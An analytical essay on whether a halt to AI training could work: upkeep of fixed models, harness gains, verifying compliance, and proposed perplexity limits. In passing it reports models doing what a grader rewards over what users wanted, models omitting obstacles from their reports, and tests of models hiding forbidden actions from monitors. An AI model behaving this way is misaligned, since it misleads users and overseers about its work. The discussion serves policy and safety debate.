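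Existing models are already good at some of this work. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A model that can help with mathematics this hard can presumably help with the theory of training too. But a mathematician can check a proof on paper, whereas a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it often requires a large run, which the halt forbids. A long halt would leave laboratories with a growing list of promising ideas and little knowledge of which ones work.

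It is unclear how well today's models would choose among those ideas. GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score on TasteVal, a test meant to measure judgement about experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, cautions that the test may instead measure skill at designing experiments and that leaked material may have raised the score. Even so, he doubts that poor judgement will hold back automated AI research for long. He also finds that the model often does what an automatic grader would reward instead of what the user wanted. Leaving it to do research unsupervised would therefore be risky, and having people check everything would slow the work.

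A halt could forbid laboratories from using their models in this way, much as OpenAI and Anthropic restricted some internal use in 2026. This would be difficult because safety work uses the same skills, and often the same code, as capability work. A researcher who asks a model to find out why a training run produced reckless behaviour also learns how to train a better model.

### Keeping a fixed model fit for use

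Unlike plutonium, a model's weights do not decay. A copy from 2026 will contain the same numbers in 2036, but by then attackers will have found new tricks, users will ask about more recent events, and people will have discovered faults that nobody noticed at first. Developers can deal with many of these problems without changing the weights.

| Problem | Repair around the model | When new training may be necessary |
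|---|---|---|
| Security flaw in the surrounding software | An ordinary software update | Not needed |
| New trick for getting forbidden help | Filters on requests and answers | Attackers keep finding wordings that the filters miss |
| Harmful or dishonest habit | New instructions, fewer tools, or a return to an older version | The habit appears in situations the instructions did not foresee |
| Outdated knowledge | Web search or supplied documents | Old assumptions distort the model's work even when it has the new facts |

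OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models more often failed to mention obstacles in their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. A fix like this works only within that product, so anyone who runs the same model in other software has to add the instructions too.

Fresh knowledge is the easiest of these needs to meet. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex beating a randomised challenge in the computer game *Slay the Spire 2*. The game came out after the model's training data ended, but the model could work it out as it played. However, looking up or working out new facts every time takes extra computation, and a model may fail to detect that something it learned in training is out of date.

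Many misuse filters are small AI models that have to be trained, and Anthropic needed a new one before it could end its summer pause. A halt that forbade every change to any model's weights would stop companies from updating these filters on their existing products. It would need to exempt at least small models that only detect misuse.

An AI counterpart of stockpile stewardship would begin with inspection. Staff would regularly examine a sample of conversations and agents' actions, repeat a fixed set of tests, and pay people to attack the system. They could do this much more thoroughly than the weapons laboratories, because they could still run the complete model as often as they liked during a halt on training. A fault like the W52 warhead's would be much less likely to stay hidden.

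The programme would also need a way to approve repairs that require training. A company could show an outside reviewer that instructions and filters had failed, propose a limited amount of fine-tuning, and compare the model's abilities before and after. Limiting computation alone would not be enough, because a repair can also make a model more capable. InstructGPT's fine-tuning was a repair that made the model do what people asked, and it also produced one of the largest gains in the 2023 survey.

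Inspectors would have to retest the model whenever its harness improved, even if the weights stayed the same. If a company tested a model's hacking skills with a simple harness and customers later used a much better one, the original result would no longer show how dangerous the model was. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, with precautions starting before a model reaches the level of capability known to be dangerous. Some people propose limiting capability instead of training, but they would face the same problem.

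Sales of existing models would probably pay for all this upkeep. That income would be more secure than the funding NNSA had for its programme to predict how warheads age. But a company that couldn't sell a new model would also have a strong reason to spend the same money on making the old one more capable.

### Whether the gains would run out

Supporters of a training pause can reply that improvements to a fixed model have a limit. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, going from 10 attempts to 20 adds 23 percentage points, but going from 20 to 40 adds only about 10 and takes twice as much extra computation. ARC Prize says that scores typically level off as models get more time to think. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose 16 points from medium to high effort, but only 8 more from high to maximum.

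New training still makes a large difference. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, less than two months later by the release dates in ARC Prize's *Results*. The 99.9 per cent that OpenAI advertised for Astra came from the adapted setup, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* complained. But GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38 per cent on the public games with the same kind of help, so most of the improvement under OpenAI's own settings came from the new model.

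Methods for improving a fixed model also depend partly on earlier training. Davidson and colleagues noted that enhancements often work only once a model is large enough, and that step-by-step reasoning helps bigger models more. If so, each newly trained model makes further gains possible, and a halt to training would end this source of improvement. They did not know how much several enhancements could improve a model when combined.

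The strongest evidence that capability would keep growing is again the harness that took GPT-5.6 Sol to 95 per cent. On this one test, better software improved an old model nearly as much as the next generation of training did. The same is unlikely to be true of most work, because few jobs let an agent test its theories as easily as a puzzle game does. If it were true, a training pause would do little for as long as programmers kept finding better harnesses.

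Once a harness scores 100 per cent on a test, that test also can't measure any further improvement. ARC Prize plans to launch a harder test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. It has promised to report results for both the standard and the adapted setups, which should help separate what the model contributes from what the software does. A better experiment would keep one model unchanged for a year, try each new harness on it, and compare it with newly trained models on tasks the builders had never seen.

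Until someone does that, a training halt would most likely lead to fairly quick gains followed by slower ones. Developers have had little reason to fully optimize a model they expected to replace within months, so they would probably find much to improve at first. After that, progress on the hardest tasks would depend increasingly on abilities the models lacked. It is uncertain how soon gains would slow, and the permitted forms of fine-tuning could delay the slowdown.

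## Whether a halt to AI training could be checked and kept

An idle shipyard or a quiet test site is evidence that a country has stopped building or testing. A pause on training alone would leave no such evidence, because data centres would stay just as busy running existing models. Participants would need another way to tell whether the others had stopped training.

### What outsiders can see of a training run

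Seismometers can often record a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. A training run has no comparable effect outside the building. The chips draw electricity and give off heat, so analysts can estimate how many a large data centre holds from satellite photographs of its power lines and cooling equipment, but they can't tell from the photographs what the chips are calculating.

The same chips can train a model or run it, because both tasks consist mostly of the same kind of multiplication. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the chips multiply the numbers that represent the question by the model's weights, layer after layer, to produce the next token. Pretraining adds a step in which the chips work backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much computation as making the prediction. A ban on chips that can train models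 would therefore take away most of the chips that keep existing models in use.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of it is inference.

A forbidden run could also be a small part of what a data centre does. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ training operations a second in practice, so 100,000 of them would need about a month for a run of 10²⁶ operations. With cooling, they would draw around 140 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre could hold seven times as many chips and, if the work divided efficiently among them, finish the run in about four days and serve customers for the other 99 per cent of the year.

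Training runs of less than 10²⁶ operations are enough to produce leading models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. If outsiders misjudged the training of products on public sale, they would probably do no better with a secret run.

Cheating is also harder to deter when it can be done quickly, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. Inspectors might have only days or weeks to notice a training run, whereas a navy had years to notice a rival's new battleship.

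### Proposed checks and their weaknesses

One of the most detailed plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of AI far beyond human ability. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Additional training of an existing model could use no more than 10²³ operations. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility open to monitoring.

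MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep using current AI applications, but it is stricter than a pause on training alone. It would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. Without such a ban, better methods could eventually make even a training run below the limit dangerous.

MIRI and other researchers would combine several kinds of check, since each has gaps:

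| Check | What it could show | How a cheat might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by data centres | Who runs each large site, and what they say they use it for | Leave out a site, or report training as inference |
| Chip records | Who bought each chip and where it should be | Use smuggled chips, or chips sold before the records began |
| Workload classification | Whether power use and network traffic look like training | Disguise the traffic, or split the run between sites |
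| Inspection | Whether the chips are there and what software they run | Use an undeclared site, or falsify the logs |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Work that instruments miss | Keep the team small and loyal |

A pause on training alone would depend especially on workload classification, which means telling permitted uses of chips from forbidden uses of the same chips. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips work in step and exchange adjustments to the weights every few seconds, so the traffic between them is heavy and regular. When a model is serving customers, requests arrive at irregular times and small groups of chips can process them independently. This difference makes an honest operator's training run fairly easy to recognise, but a dishonest operator could disguise the pattern with dummy calculations or use training methods that exchange adjustments less often.

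Inspectors could also require operators to record what every chip did, and could then repeat a random sample of the calculations on a computer the inspectors trust. If an operator used 1 per cent of its chip time for forbidden training and recorded it as inference, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of including some of it. This works well only if the records cover every chip and repeating a calculation can expose a false entry, so it would not detect training in an undeclared data centre.

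*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually check large-scale AI development this way, but engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices.

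Inspection also raises the conflict between transparency and security that prevented other arms agreements. An inspector who can see enough to rule out secret training might also learn a company's methods, or what an intelligence agency asks its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a partial solution for companies. Outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory, as some supervisors do in banks, with access much like an employee's. They would check both finished models and the way the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Evaluators could find a breach that satellites would miss, but a rival government is much less likely to let them in than a company is.

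Advocates of a halt have good reasons to think it could be checked. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print their finest features. A few governments could therefore keep track of most new chips. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because they need enormous amounts of power and take many months to build. Monitoring could improve with funding too, as it did for nuclear tests. In 1958 seismologists were poor at distinguishing small nuclear explosions from earthquakes, but they became much better after governments paid for research and monitoring stations.

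That is a strong argument for paying for AI verification before anyone needs it. It is weaker evidence that verification would succeed, because training methods change every year, whereas the physics of earthquakes stayed the same while seismologists studied it. If developers learn to make strong models with fewer chips, inspectors will have to look for smaller runs in more places. Chip records would also be little help in finding chips that have already been smuggled.

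### Companies and states that would rather not stop alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to race or slow down. Each can win customers by racing if the other slows down, and would lose even more by slowing down if the other races. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

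In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its own commitment. Since 2023, its safety policy had required it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors moved ahead. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said it would still delay development if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, and it promised regular public reports on risk.

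Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the dropped commitment. Critics have a point that a promise to pause is worth little if it lapses when competition intensifies. But Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a long pause, since a company that stopped alone for a year would have little influence over those that continued.

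Companies will sometimes accept a shorter delay. According to Faisal, besides the pauses in the summer and September, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because it was concerned about AI speeding up its own development. This was closer to a training-only pause than the company's earlier repairs to its training environments. But Anthropic chose the delay itself, and six weeks sets a company back much less than a halt with no end date.

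New models also matter to a company's value. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to go public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who believe that figure are presumably counting on much more capable models than today's. If every company stopped training, Anthropic could still sell Claude and would save the cost of new runs. But competitors could catch up on everything around the model, and customers would have less reason to pay more for a model that no longer improved.

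In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports coordination with China on safety but also wants to keep restrictions on exporting chips to it. Those restrictions leave fewer organisations able to train the strongest models, which should make a halt easier to arrange. They could also make China resent a halt as a way to preserve America's lead, much as Japan resented its smaller share of battleships.

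A halt is harder to apply to models with open weights, which anyone can download. Once a company publishes the weights, nobody can recall every copy. This protects continued use if the company closes, but it also lets other people fine-tune the model on their own chips, and nobody can make them install a security fix. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a July letter in support of open-weight models. In its response, Anthropic warned that hostile governments and attackers could benefit from AI, but said it had never advocated banning such models.

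A halt could cover the training of new open-weight models without restricting those already published. It would still need every country with a capable developer to join. Otherwise, a company outside the halt could publish a stronger model, and users everywhere could switch to it, even in countries whose laboratories followed the rules.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

"Pacing the Frontier" was a statement by employees of leading AI companies, published on 28 July 2026. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an online copy of the list, gives 1,134 signatories on that day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind.

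More than 1,200 AI workers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories. He said that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from someone outside the companies, and did not want a pause.

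The signatories made the request because they feared that AI systems would begin to design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. A government could meet the request by paying for chip monitoring or agreeing with other countries on inspection methods, and training could continue at full speed in the meantime.

Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the statement is less independent of company policy than an employee petition might seem. Still, it was unusual for so many people at competing companies to say publicly that they lacked a way to slow down together. The statement is good evidence that they want verification, but it does little to show that they support a halt.

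### Perplexity as a limit

Any agreement also needs a measure of what it limits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability pᵢ at each of N positions, then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better prediction allows better compression. A model with a perplexity of 8 needs an average of three bits to encode each token, while one with a perplexity of 4 needs two.

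Pachocki argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from predicting text, and that other methods mainly make use of it. He published OpenAI's measurements going back to GPT-3.5, although this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Laboratories could use perplexity and other measurements to set common limits, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

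OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people as a way to keep people in control. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. This amounts to a conditional halt, because a company that reached a limit without those safeguards would have to stop.

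Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes its immediate effect, though making developers prove that it is safe to continue would be a real change if someone enforced it.

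On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever the model gains afterwards. His examples compare OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests:

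| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives some support to Kaplan's argument. The best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the faster rise, but the three models with nearly the same loss are hard to explain without it.

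Kaplan's second objection, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), was that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model weaker. Laboratories also measure loss on different texts and in different units, so their figures are not directly comparable. A common limit would require a common test text, which every developer would have to keep out of its training data.

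His third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models behaviour their developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time to find better training methods. Navies made a similar shift when they moved money from battleships to cruisers, but with AI the permitted activity might also be the more dangerous one.

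These objections are convincing against a limit based only on loss, but less so against Pachocki's full proposal, which left room for other measurements. A test of the finished model comes too late to prevent its training, whereas researchers can use loss, as Kaplan acknowledges, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Kaplan would track a model's capability after all training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with embedded auditors checking the results. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already warned that laws built around the scale of pretraining were losing their basis as companies turned to other methods.

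Verifying a training halt is harder because it depends on which kinds of training the halt covers. Outsiders have the best chance of detecting a large pretraining run, but a halt on pretraining alone would miss the work behind much of recent progress. Extending the halt to reinforcement learning would cover that work, which looks much more like ordinary use and is therefore harder to detect.

### Who would decide that a halt should end

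In 2026, the companies decided for themselves when to end their pauses. Karpf objects to leaving such decisions to an industry with so much money at stake. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but this leaves open who would authorize training to resume.

In the United States, Congress could give the decision to a regulator. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the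 government block dangerous models. However, blocking a release is almost the reverse of a training-only pause, because a company could keep training stronger models and using them internally.

An American regulator could not decide for China when a halt should end. MIRI's draft would keep its halt in place until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call required broad scientific agreement and public support. Neither proposal specifies how many scientists must agree or how low the risk must be, and governments that wanted different outcomes could argue about both for years.

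The evidence would also be hard to collect. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (making models act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. A reviewer could test progress on monitoring by having a model try to hide a forbidden action and recording how often the monitors catch it. Continued use would help, because millions of real conversations and tasks would reveal faults that a laboratory had not thought to look for.

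Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to study current models. He dismisses the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the risks, and compares studying them to doing human psychology experiments on bacteria. But the comparison also weakens his case for studying today's models. If people could learn so little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, success with today's models may not prove that much stronger ones would be safe, even if a reviewer could be confident about the next small step.

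According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of improvements in training algorithms as early as 2027. If a halt lasted through such a burst and then ended all at once, the first large run could produce a model far stronger than any that reviewers had tested. This favours ending a halt in stages, with a limit on the size of the first new runs and a review before each increase.

A country might also leave before the others agreed to end the halt. Japan gave two years' notice of its withdrawal, which gave other navies time to design and begin new ships. Any AI company could resume training within days, because continued use of existing systems would keep its data centres running and its engineers employed. A sudden withdrawal would therefore be more tempting but also less useful, since competitors could restart almost as quickly once they found out.
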